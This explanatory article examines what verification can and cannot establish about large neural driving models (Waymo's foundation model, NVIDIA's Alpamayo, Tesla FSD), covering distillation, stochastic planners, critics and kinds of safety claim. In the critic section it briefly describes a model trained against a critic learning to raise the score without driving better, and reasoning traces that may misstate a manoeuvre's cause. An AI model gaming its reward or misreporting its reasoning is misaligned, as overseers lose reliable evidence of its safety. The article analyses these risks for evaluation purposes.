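# What safety methods can and cannot verify about large AI models that drive cars

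## How self-driving cars work and what it means to verify one

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by hardware and software instead of a person. Engineers call this hardware and software the automated driving system, or ADS. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines an ADS as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to events on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other people, but not choosing where and when to travel.

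Early developers split this task among separate programs and wrote many of the rules by hand. Large neural networks, some of which also process language, now do part or all of the work. The change matters for judging whether a car is fit for public roads, because ordinary ways of checking software assume that somebody wrote down what the software should do.

### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

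Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres per second, past a row of parked vehicles. Twenty metres ahead, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, two metres to the right of the car's centre line, and crosses the road at 1.2 metres per second. If the car neither brakes nor steers, it reaches the pedestrian's path 1.8 seconds later, when the pedestrian is almost directly in front of it.

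In the classic modular pipeline, a chain of programs drives the car. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Jiang, Huang and colleagues, lists the modules as perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. It associates the design with the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars.

Perception turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, moving left at 1.2 metres per second. Localization works out where the car itself is. Prediction extends the motion of each object over the next few seconds and, in this example, finds that the pedestrian's path crosses the car's. The planner then chooses a response and outputs a trajectory, which gives the car's planned positions and times over the next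 few seconds. In early vehicles, the planner was often either a finite-state machine, which switches between modes such as "follow lane" and "stop" according to written rules, or a search through possible paths. Control converts the trajectory into brake and steering commands and corrects the car when it strays from the plan.

A car at speed *v* that starts braking after a delay *τ*, and then slows at a constant rate *a*, needs a distance of *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 40 km/h, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, that is about 16 metres, so the car stops 4 metres short of the pedestrian. If perception takes another half second to distinguish the pedestrian from the van, the stopping distance grows to more than 21 metres. The car then hits the pedestrian at about 15 km/h, even though prediction, planning and control all worked correctly on the data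 they had.

Jiang and colleagues describe such pipelines as reliable in common conditions but brittle at the boundaries between modules, where errors pass downstream without correction. These boundaries also let engineers test each module on its own. After a crash, engineers can read the logged object list and find, for example, the half second when a pedestrian was missing from it.

### The same decision in one network

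An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents a common form of the output as a list of waypoints, {(*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), …}, each a position the car should reach at a set future time.

In the pedestrian example, the camera images enter the network as numbers, three colour values for every pixel. A good output would be the waypoints (5.6, 0), (10.4, 0), (13.7, 0), (15.5, 0), (15.8, 0), with distances in metres and half a second between points. The gaps shrink because the car is braking. The network can produce this output without the word "pedestrian" appearing anywhere between the pixels and the waypoints, and without any code written specifically to make the car stop for people.

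The network learns when to brake through training, for which Hu and colleagues describe two main methods. In imitation learning, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs resemble what expert drivers did in recordings. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and the algorithm makes those that score higher more likely. With either method, the developers choose the data, the score and the network's structure, but they do not directly specify the driving behaviour that results.

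Actual systems often fall between the two designs. Many end-to-end models have extra outputs that label objects or estimate depth, which developers add because they improve training. Engineers can inspect these outputs, and a pedestrian missing from them would be a useful warning. A correctly labelled pedestrian is weaker evidence, since the trajectory may come from a different branch of the network that did not use the label.

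### Models that take in language

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, often text and images from across the internet, and then adapted to many tasks. Inputs and outputs vary between models. Foundation models are attractive for driving because they can provide general knowledge that driving data may lack. For example, Jiang and colleagues say that broad training supplies the link between a siren and giving way, which task-specific labels often miss.

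A vision-language model, or VLM, is a foundation model that takes images and text and produces text. Given the street scene and a question about hazards, it might return a sentence about a pedestrian stepping out from behind a white van, but that sentence does not move the car. Jiang and colleagues warn that the model may also describe a hazard that does not exist.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a VLM extended to produce actions. Hu and colleagues write it as

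*a* = *H*(*F*(*x* | *θ*)).

Here *x* is the input, typically images from six to eight cameras, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's own speed and steering angle. *F* is the VLM, and *θ* is its weights. *H* is the action head, which converts the VLM's internal result into an action *a*. The action may be a set of waypoints, direct values for steering, throttle and brake, or text that another program translates into motion. Some VLAs also produce a written explanation. EMMA, trained on data from the robotaxi company Waymo, is one of the better-known VLAs. A VLA that goes straight from sensor data to a trajectory is also an end-to-end model, but many end-to-end models don't process language.

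Hu and colleagues present VLAs as easier to interpret than networks that map images directly to actions. Jiang and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the explanations language models attach to their driving plans offer no formal guarantee of safety. These views are compatible, because a readable explanation may help a person spot a mistake without limiting what the car does next.

### Who is driving, and under which conditions

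None of these designs determines whether a human still has to watch the road. A manufacturer could put the same network into a car with an attentive driver or into one with no driver at all. SAE International's levels of automation record this division of labour:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Backup after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
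| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver must still monitor the system, correct its mistakes and handle whatever it cannot recognise. SAE International calls this driver support and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel needs at least Level 4, where the system must also handle its own failures. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition, perhaps on the shoulder or in its lane.

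People may still help a Level 4 car from a distance. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The ADS still does the driving. If the remote person steers and brakes, that counts as remote driving, which is not driving automation.

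A level describes the roles the manufacturer designed for the driver and the system, not how well the system drives, so a poor Level 4 system is still Level 4. Safety records from different levels therefore measure different things. When a supervised car passes the van without incident, the outcome reflects both the driver and the software, so it does not show what the software would have done by itself.

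The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. A vehicle can leave its ODD during a trip, for example when rain sets in or lane lines fade. At Levels 3 and 4, the ADS has to determine when conditions call for a fallback, so verifying it includes checking that it can recognise the edge of its ODD.

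An operational design domain (ODD) narrows what must be verified a good deal, since a car that never drives in snow needs no evidence about snow. It helps much less with rare events, because a city service can exclude fog or fast roads but can hardly exclude pedestrians who step out from behind vans.

### Verification, validation and assurance

In everyday speech, verifying a car's safety means making sure of it in any way, but engineers divide this work into verification and validation. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, the statements of what it "shall" do. Validation shows that the product achieves its intended purpose in the environment where people will use it, so it also tests whether the requirements are right for the real world.

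Suppose the requirement is that the car, at 40 km/h, must stop at least one metre short of any pedestrian who appears 20 metres or more ahead. The car in the example needs 16 metres to stop, so it stops 4 metres short of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and passes. On the next street, a child runs out 12 metres ahead and the car hits the child. It has still met the requirement, which doesn't cover anyone closer than 20 metres. A careful driver would have slowed down beside the parked vans before anyone appeared. More verification against the same requirement would never reveal that the requirement is wrong, so somebody has to notice it.

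Validation is harder than verification because there is no complete list of requirements to work through. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADSs) call for them to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. That is a sensible goal, but it is far from a set of requirements that an engineer could test one at a time.

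ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Evidence needs an argument to connect it to the claim, and that argument usually relies on assumptions. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian dummy in 500 out of 500 runs on a test track. To use this result as evidence that the car will stop for pedestrians in a city, one has to make assumptions that the runs don't test, including that the dummy looks enough like a person to the car's cameras and that the runs resemble the situations in which people really step into the road.

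### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Tests of a driving model come in two basic forms. An open-loop test feeds the model a recording of a human's drive and compares the model's outputs with what the driver did. A common score is the average distance between the model's waypoints and the positions the human's car reached. The test is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but the model's outputs don't affect the recording. If the model brakes too late, the next image still comes from the human's car, which had already slowed down.

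Very different mistakes can also get the same score. Suppose the human driver stopped one metre short of the pedestrian. A model whose waypoints all lie 1.5 metres behind the recorded ones stops early and does no harm, while one whose waypoints all lie 1.5 metres ahead hits the pedestrian, yet both have an average error of 1.5 metres.

In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs change what happens next. If the model brakes late for a pedestrian, the next images show the pedestrian closer, and the model has to respond to the situation it created. Such a test requires a simulator, a test track or a real road. Jiang and colleagues report that the performance of end-to-end models has varied widely between types of scenario in closed-loop evaluations, so a good average may hide a type of situation that the model handles badly.

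### Why a learned planner is hard to check

These systems are difficult to verify because harmful events are rare, the range of possible inputs is vast, and the planner's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that people wrote.

A car may pass thousands of parked vans before somebody steps out from behind one at the worst moment, so recordings contain few examples of such events to train or test a model on. Hu and colleagues describe the ability of image-to-action models to generalise as fragile in rare scenarios that are underrepresented in the training data.

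A self-driving car has too many possible inputs to test them all. Eight cameras with a million pixels each produce 24 million colour values at every instant. If each value has 256 possible settings, the number of different inputs has about 58 million digits. Nearly all of these inputs are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a definition that separates the realistic ones from the rest. A low sun or a van of another colour changes many of the values at once, though a human driver would hardly notice.

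The number of possible inputs doesn't by itself prevent verification. A hand-written sorting program also accepts more inputs than anyone could try, but engineers can still prove it correct because the code contains the rule it follows for every list. A hand-written planner allows some of the same reasoning. An engineer can read its rule for pedestrians crossing the road and see that it treats a person at 19 metres like a person at 20. When a learned planner passes a test with a pedestrian at 20 metres, the result only shows how it behaved at that distance, in that light and beside that van. Extending the result to 19 metres relies on the network behaving similarly for similar inputs. It often does, but nothing in the way developers build it guarantees this. Jiang and colleagues list opaque reasoning among the persistent problems of end-to-end driving, which complicates both auditing and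 verification.

Verification also requires a specification to check the system against. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property, as a tool for modular systems. Each module has defined inputs and outputs, so an engineer can state a property for them to satisfy. A network trained by imitation has recordings of driving instead of a specification. These recordings show what some drivers did in some situations, including their bad habits, but don't establish what the car should do in a situation that none of those drivers met.

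## Where large models sit in the driving decision

A large model can choose the car's trajectory itself, advise another planner, train a smaller model that goes into the car, or review and label recorded driving. These roles need different safety evidence because their errors have different consequences. If a planning model misses a pedestrian behind a van, the car may hit that person within two seconds. A reviewing model that misses the same pedestrian in a recording causes no immediate injury, but engineers may never learn that the car nearly hit someone.

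The same model can fill several roles, and NVIDIA offers its largest driving model for all four. Engineers therefore need to know what the model does in a particular car or test programme before they can say what to verify.

### The model as planner

That model is Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model (VLA) with about 34 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. NVIDIA released it in August 2026, and anyone can download the parameters. In the pedestrian example from the previous section, it would work as follows.

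The driving decision starts with camera images. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the document published with the model, lists the inputs as four recent frames per camera, the car's recent motion, and text such as a navigation instruction. With the maximum of seven cameras, that makes 28 images. An encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units that a language model processes. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes the first model in the family, reports 160 tokens for an image of 448 by 280 pixels. At that rate, 28 images would give 4,480 tokens.

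The reasoner, a vision-language model (VLM) with 32 billion parameters, processes these tokens and writes a reasoning trace, which here might read "Stop because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the parked van." NVIDIA calls this a Chain-of-Causation trace because the training examples tie each driving decision to causes visible in the scene, but the cause given in a particular trace may not be the real cause of the manoeuvre.

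A second network with about 2 billion parameters, the action expert, then produces the trajectory. In the Alpamayo-R1 design, the expert receives the reasoner's stored intermediate results for the images, the car's motion and the trace, so it has much more information than the trace's finished text. Whether the trace mentions a pedestrian doesn't determine whether that pedestrian affects the trajectory.

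The expert outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair holds an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*, which says how sharply the path bends. Simple equations of motion turn the pairs into positions. For speed *v* and heading *θ*, with a time step Δ*T* of 0.1 seconds, they are

*v*ᵢ₊₁ = *v*ᵢ + Δ*T* *a*ᵢ

*θ*ᵢ₊₁ = *θ*ᵢ + Δ*T* *κ*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + ½Δ*T*² *κ*ᵢ*a*ᵢ.

The car then advances along its heading at the average of the old and new speeds. If it travels at 11.1 metres per second and the first pair is (−6, 0), its speed falls to 10.5 metres per second and it moves 1.08 metres straight ahead. Repeating this 64 times gives a trajectory of 6.4 seconds.

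These equations rule out some absurd plans, such as one in which the car jumps sideways. A plan can still satisfy them when the road is too icy for the planned braking or someone is standing in the way.

### Why the same input can give different trajectories

The action expert uses diffusion, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a plausible output. Alpamayo-R1 uses a closely related method, flow matching, which is easier to understand.

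During training, the algorithm takes the accelerations and curvatures *a* from a recorded drive and mixes them with random noise *ε*:

*a*ₛ = *s a* + (1 − *s*) *ε*.

At *s* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *s* = 1 it is the recorded drive. The expert receives the mixture, the value of *s* and the information about the scene, and learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction that leads from the noise to the drive. In use there is no recorded drive. The computer draws fresh noise, asks the expert for a direction, moves a tenth of the way and repeats this ten times:

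*a*ₛ₊₀.₁ = *a*ₛ + 0.1 × (predicted direction).

A simplified example with one number shows why developers accept this detour. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist. In the recordings, half of the drivers accelerated at 1 metre per second squared to overtake, and half braked at 1 metre per second squared to stay behind. A network trained to output one number with the smallest average squared error would learn the mean, zero, and the car would keep closing in on the cyclist at a constant speed, which none of the recorded drivers did.

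A perfectly trained flow-matching network instead produces one of two reasonable manoeuvres, depending on the noise. If the noise is 0.5, the ten steps take the value through 0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.35, 0.35, 0.40, 0.53, 0.69, 0.84 and finally 1.00, so the car overtakes. If the noise is −0.5, the same steps with the signs reversed end at −1.00, and the car stays behind.

The reasoning trace adds a second source of chance. At each step the reasoner assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer draws one at random. NVIDIA's example code for Alpamayo 2 Super sets the "temperature" of this draw to 0.6, which favours likely tokens without excluding the others. If one continuation is four times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is about ten times as likely at 0.6 (4^(1/0.6)). Between these two, the computer would still draw the less likely one about once in eleven draws.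 Because the action expert uses the trace, a different trace can lead to a different trajectory.

The example code also fixes the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate its noise, so everyone who runs the code on the same set-up should get the same result. Fixing the seed in a car would help investigators replay an incident, but it would do little to make the car behave more consistently on the road, because the cameras never record exactly the same pixels twice.

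To verify a planner that uses random sampling, engineers must estimate how often each situation occurs and how likely the planner is to pick an unsafe trajectory in it. A single successful run tests only one sampled trajectory in one situation. If a planner fails to brake for a pedestrian in 2% of runs on identical images, engineers who repeat the test 20 times have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no failures.

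To compute the main open-loop score it reports for Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA draws six trajectories from the model and counts only the one closest to the recorded drive. This measures whether the six include a good plan, but not whether the car, which can follow only one, would follow it.

Earlier planners of this type had no separate action expert. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes one example, EMMA, a research model that Waymo introduced in 2024. EMMA is a single large model based on Google's Gemini. It takes in camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and a text description of the car's past motion, and it outputs future waypoints. This design is simple, but the language model has to do the whole driving task. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA moved away from producing waypoints as text tokens because generating them one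 by one is slow and nothing in the process keeps them consistent with how a car moves.

### The model as adviser

Hu and colleagues describe DriveVLM, another early design, as a VLM that writes a rationale or a decision while a classical planner computes the path. They call such systems dual-system designs because they combine a slow model for deliberation with a fast planner for action.

Waymo's current system has a similar division, although the parts are more closely connected. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes what the company calls the Waymo Foundation Model, which has three main components:

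- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that carry learned information in a form people can't read directly. This is the fast part.
- The driving VLM, trained using Gemini and then adapted to Waymo's driving data, works from camera images. It handles scenes in which the meaning of what the cameras show matters as much as its position. This is the slow part.
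- The world decoder takes the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces detailed maps, generates the car's trajectories and supplies signals for checking them.

Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that only looks for free space could drive past. The VLM can recognise the fire and send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, and calls the VLM's contributions "hints". Waymo also warns there that a VLM alone reacts too slowly to control the car from moment to moment and does not locate objects accurately enough.

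The delay determines which hazards a hint can help with. Suppose the VLM needs two seconds to process a scene (an invented figure). At 40 km/h, the car travels 22 metres in that time. If a burning vehicle is 100 metres ahead, the car still has 78 metres left, which is enough to stop or turn. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the hint arrives too late to prevent a collision. The fast part of the system must therefore avoid the pedestrian without the VLM's help, and evidence about the VLM can't show whether it will.

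For slower hazards, the VLM has to be accurate and the world decoder has to use its hint correctly. Engineers could test this by running one simulated scene several times, with a correct hint, no hint, a late hint and a false hint. If the car drives past the fire in every run, the VLM's accuracy makes no difference. If a false report of fire, perhaps caused by manhole steam, makes the car brake hard on a fast road, the VLM has added a danger that the planner alone did not have. A safe adviser system needs a planner that follows good hints and limits the damage from bad ones, and those two aims are in tension.

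How easily engineers can investigate a mistake depends on the form of the advice. DriveVLM's decisions are text, which engineers can log and read. Waymo's components exchange embeddings, which carry more information but are harder to interpret. Waymo also keeps readable representations of objects and road elements, partly so that a separate validation layer in the car can check the trajectories.

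Instead of a trajectory, Alpamayo 2 Super can also output what NVIDIA calls meta-actions, such as "yield", "stop" or "change lanes", for another company's planner to carry out. "Stop" is correct for the pedestrian behind the van, but it does not specify whether to stop within 16 metres or 25. The car can still hit someone even when the meta-action is correct, so testing the meta-actions cannot replace testing the planner.

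### The model as teacher

Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in ordinary cars. At two bytes per parameter, its 34 billion parameters take up about 69 gigabytes. DRIVE AGX Thor, the in-car computer NVIDIA intends its driving models to run on, has 64 gigabytes of memory in total. Waymo says its largest models are also too big to make real-time decisions in the car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud.

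Both companies therefore use distillation, in which a large teacher model helps train a small student model. In output supervision, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, such as its trajectories. In feature supervision, it learns to reproduce some of the teacher's internal results as well. A simple form of the training objective is to make

*L* = average over scenes *x* of *d*(*S*(*x*), *T*(*x*))

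as small as possible, where *T*(*x*) is the teacher's output, *S*(*x*) is the student's and *d* measures the difference between them.

In distillation, the teacher can supply an answer for any scene, even one that no expert ever drove through, and its answers can be more informative than one recorded trajectory. But the student's average error can be small even when it fails badly in rare cases. Suppose the student's waypoints lie 0.1 metres from the teacher's in every one of a million training scenes. Now suppose the gap is 5 metres in 100 of those scenes, all with pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, and the student hits people for whom the teacher stops. The average rises only to 0.1005 metres, a change nobody would notice on the training curve.

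Developers usually shrink the model further through quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If a simple scheme spaces them evenly between −1 and 1, a parameter of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Each rounding error is small, but a driving model has billions of parameters, and the errors can add up as signals pass from layer to layer. Most trajectories will barely change, but rounding can change the manoeuvre if the model was close to the boundary between braking and continuing.

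There is a simple limit on how far evidence about the teacher carries over. On the same set of scenes,

P(student unsafe) ≤ P(teacher unsafe) + P(student differs from teacher in a way that matters).

If the teacher plans badly in one scene in a million, and tests show only that the student departs from it in fewer than one in a thousand, the student may plan badly in about one scene in a thousand. To claim the teacher's rate for the student, engineers would have to show that the two differ in no more than about one scene in a million, which takes about as many scenes as testing the student directly. The comparison saves labour, because a computer can compare two trajectories without a person judging each one. Engineers also have to run it with the final, quantised student on the car's own chip, since any later change could alter the student's behaviour.

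NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) shows how much the model in the car can differ from a larger one. In November 2026, the company released Alpamayo 2 Edge, meant to run on DRIVE AGX Thor. Its reasoner has 2 billion parameters, compared with the larger model's 32 billion, although both reasoners come from NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family. NVIDIA then trained it further with closed-loop reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving in simulation instead of agreement with a teacher model. The company says that preserving the quality of reasoning and driving at a smaller size is a key challenge.

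The Edge model also writes a reasoning trace only when it needs one, to save computing time in routine driving. This makes it necessary to verify that a network can recognise when a scene isn't routine. If it treats a partly hidden pedestrian as part of a row of parked vans, the model won't start the reasoning that might have helped.

The Edge model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on DRIVE AGX Thor to turn a camera image into a trajectory. A car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres in that time. The model's time is well within the half-second delay assumed in the pedestrian example, but that half second also has to cover the cameras, any checks on the trajectory and the brakes.

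### The model as critic and labeller

Companies record far more driving than people can watch. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week and its simulator tens of billions. It says an AI system called the Critic examines both for undesirable behaviour, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. When the Critic flags an event, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the driving model on it, tests the result in simulation and has the Critic check the fix. A model in this role does not control the car, but it strongly influences what engineers know about the car.

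Critics miss some dangerous clips and flag some harmless ones, and both mistakes become harder to manage as dangerous events become rarer. Suppose that 100 out of a million clips show dangerous driving, and that a critic flags 90% of the dangerous clips and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 10,100 clips, fewer than 1% of which are dangerous, so people or further software have to sort through them. It also misses ten dangerous clips, but these barely affect its overall accuracy, which is about 99%. To estimate how many it misses, engineers need dangerous clips that they found in some other way, such as from crash reports, riders' complaints or random samples that people watched in full.

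Waymo argues that without a good critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". This is a sound reason to have one, but Waymo's Critic doesn't fully remove the problem because, by the company's description, it derives from the same foundation model as the driving model and the simulator. If that foundation model fails to recognise, say, a person in a wheelchair crossing backwards, the car may not yield, the simulator may not generate such people realistically and the Critic may not flag the error. Consistent results from all three would then be poor evidence that the car drove safely. Engineers can look for shared errors with checks that don't come from the same model, including human review and simple measurements such as the distance to the nearest object.

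Reasoning models need many examples of driving with explanations attached, and people write these slowly. Alpamayo 2 Super's training data include about 3.7 million reasoning traces, and for the earlier model NVIDIA said around 10% need human verification. Large models wrote the rest. If those models repeatedly make the same mistake, such as attributing a stop to a red light when a pedestrian caused it, the new model learns that mistake as if it were correct.

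*Alpamayo-R1* defines a key moment in each 20-second clip, just before the car changes its behaviour. People and models labelling the causes of a decision may use only evidence from the two seconds before that moment. Otherwise a labeller who has watched the whole clip might attribute the car's braking to a pedestrian who wasn't yet visible. NVIDIA also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade the labels through true-or-false questions, and found that its verdicts matched those of human graders 92% of the time. That is useful for comparing two versions of a labelling method, but anyone making a safety argument would need to know what the other 8% contains, since disagreements could well concentrate in unusual scenes.

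A critic can also supply the reward in training. NVIDIA's AlpaJudge scores reasoning traces, helps select training examples and provides rewards for reinforcement learning. Once developers train a model to raise a critic's score, a high score from that critic is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to score well without driving or reasoning any better. Developers therefore need a different judge for the final test.

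### What is in cars in late 2026

Waymo runs the most extensive driverless service whose operator has described the role of large models. It had reported more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026. Waymo says the cars run student models whose structure mirrors the foundation model, while the large teacher models stay in the data centre. Almost everything known about this architecture comes from the company. The miles reflect the performance of the complete service, including lidar, maps, student models and trajectory checks, so they can't show how often the VLM's hints helped or whether the service would have been less safe without them.

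Tesla uses cameras and a large neural network to drive customers' cars and, according to the company, its robotaxis. Schock's *FSD 15 ist da* (2026) reported in late November that version 15 of FSD, Tesla's driving software, had reached its first US customers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the robotaxis run the same version, but customers must still have a driver in charge. 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of the software, counted 476 Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas by 22 September 2026. Registration shows that a vehicle belongs to the fleet, but not how many miles it drives or whether anyone supervises it.

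*FSD v15和Robotaxi是同款系统，无人出租要普及了吗？* (车界通识, 2026), a Chinese commentary, relays further claims from Tesla that the network has grown from about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters and handles safety-critical situations 25 times better. The 25-fold figure is hard to use as evidence without the starting rate, the list of situations and the definition of a failure. The commentary also notes that the robotaxis, modified Model Y cars said to run the same software as customer cars, have an extra communications module and a washer for the rear camera. A dirty lens that a customer would notice and clean could blind a car with nobody in it, so a safety record from one fleet doesn't transfer to the other just because the parameters match.

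NVIDIA supplies models and computers to other companies and does not run a robotaxi service under the Alpamayo name. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet from August, lists more than 600,000 downloads of the Alpamayo models but says these should not be treated as production use. It gives around late 2026 or early 2027 as the expected date for the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models. NVIDIA had already tested the earlier model on city streets. Those tests show that the model can run fast enough in a car, but they are not a safety record. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, reported an October agreement between the two companies that includes Alpamayo and has Level 4 limousines as a goal.

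Public information about other developers is thinner, and much of it comes from their own presentations. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of an industry conference held that September, covers several of them. Momenta, a Chinese supplier that says it works with 26 carmakers, presented R7, a world model (a learned model of how driving scenes develop). Turing, a Japanese company, showed a test vehicle in which one network turns images from seven cameras into a path and control commands. At the event, NVIDIA described a car in which a classical planner and a reasoning model each propose a trajectory and an arbitration layer picks one. A PwC consultant said that such mixtures, which use rules to set safety limits and end-to-end AI to judge the situation, had become the mainstream in development.

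NVIDIA's fact sheet lists the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto as partners for its in-car computers and reference vehicle design, separately from users of Alpamayo. The listing does not show which models drive the two companies' cars. Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving models, appears in the fact sheet only as the creator of LingoQA, a test of how well models answer questions about driving scenes. Answering such questions is closer to an adviser's job than to a planner's.

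Outsiders can check some claims when a developer releases a model. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA published the parameters of Alpamayo 1 but did not release its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. KE:SAI could still compare the model with a much smaller one of its own, which has 68 million parameters and trains in a day on one eight-chip machine. In NVIDIA's simulator, the small model scored above both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model drives, at least in that test. Nobody outside Waymo or Tesla can run the same comparison on the networks in their robotaxis, because neither company has released them.

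## What a claim that a driving model is safe has to say

A company that calls its driving model safe may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence. A behaviour claim describes what the car does in a certain kind of situation, for example that it always stops for a school bus showing red lights. A rate claim describes how often harm occurs, for example that the car causes fewer serious injuries per mile than human drivers. A process claim describes the developer's work, for example that engineers searched for hazards, reduced them and tracked the ones that remained.

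A behaviour claim has the form "for every situation *s* in the set *S*, the car's response meets requirement *R*", so a single counterexample refutes it. Many learned planners choose a trajectory partly at random, which makes such a claim hard to defend. A more realistic claim is that the car fails in at most one in, say, 100,000 encounters.

A rate claim is that automated cars cause fewer harms per mile than human drivers. One crash does not refute it, but it means little until somebody specifies which harms count, where the cars drove and which human drivers they are being compared with. An auditor can refute a process claim even if nobody has been hurt, for example by finding a known hazard that no engineer followed up.

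### Why one claim does not imply another

A claim that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers can be true even if a claim that it always stops for school buses is false. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and causes 20 serious injuries, where human drivers would cause 80 on the same roads. The fleet also meets 10,000 stopped school buses a year and drives past 200 of them. If a child steps out in front of the car in one of every 500 such passes, the fleet hits a child about once every two and a half years. Correcting the fault would only reduce the yearly injuries from 20 to 19.6, so nobody would find it by watching the injury rate.

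Perfect behaviour at school buses doesn't guarantee a low rate of serious injuries either. A fleet that stops for all 10,000 buses may still hit enough cyclists at night to cause 120 serious injuries a year.

Showing that a developer followed a sound process does not guarantee that the car is safe, because careful engineers can miss a hazard. A careless developer can also have good results for a while, through luck or because its cars drive on easy roads. The process matters most when the developer changes the software, because miles driven and test results describe only the version that produced them. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that an update or a move to a new area weakens any prediction from past data. A sound process gives some reason to expect that engineers will catch what an update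 breaks. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes one such process, in which the company sets performance criteria for each new software version or service area and weighs the results of several methods before approving it.

### Unreasonable risk and positive risk balance

Engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this definition through ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This wording sets no numerical threshold and does not specify whose judgement counts, so a company that uses it still has to state its criteria.

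Regulators apply the idea of unreasonable risk in different ways. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, looks for a specific defect behind a pattern of losses, and Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically weighed such a defect against the vehicle's overall record. UN and EU rules use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). FAME's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines the term as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Under that definition, a claim of "no unreasonable risk" is a rate claim.

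The comparison with human drivers is also known as positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, credit the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made less harm than human driving a condition for licensing automated cars. A simple version is

Σ *r*ₖ*s*ₖ (automated cars) < Σ *r*ₖ*s*ₖ (human drivers),

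where *r*ₖ is the number of harms of kind *k* per mile and *s*ₖ is their severity.

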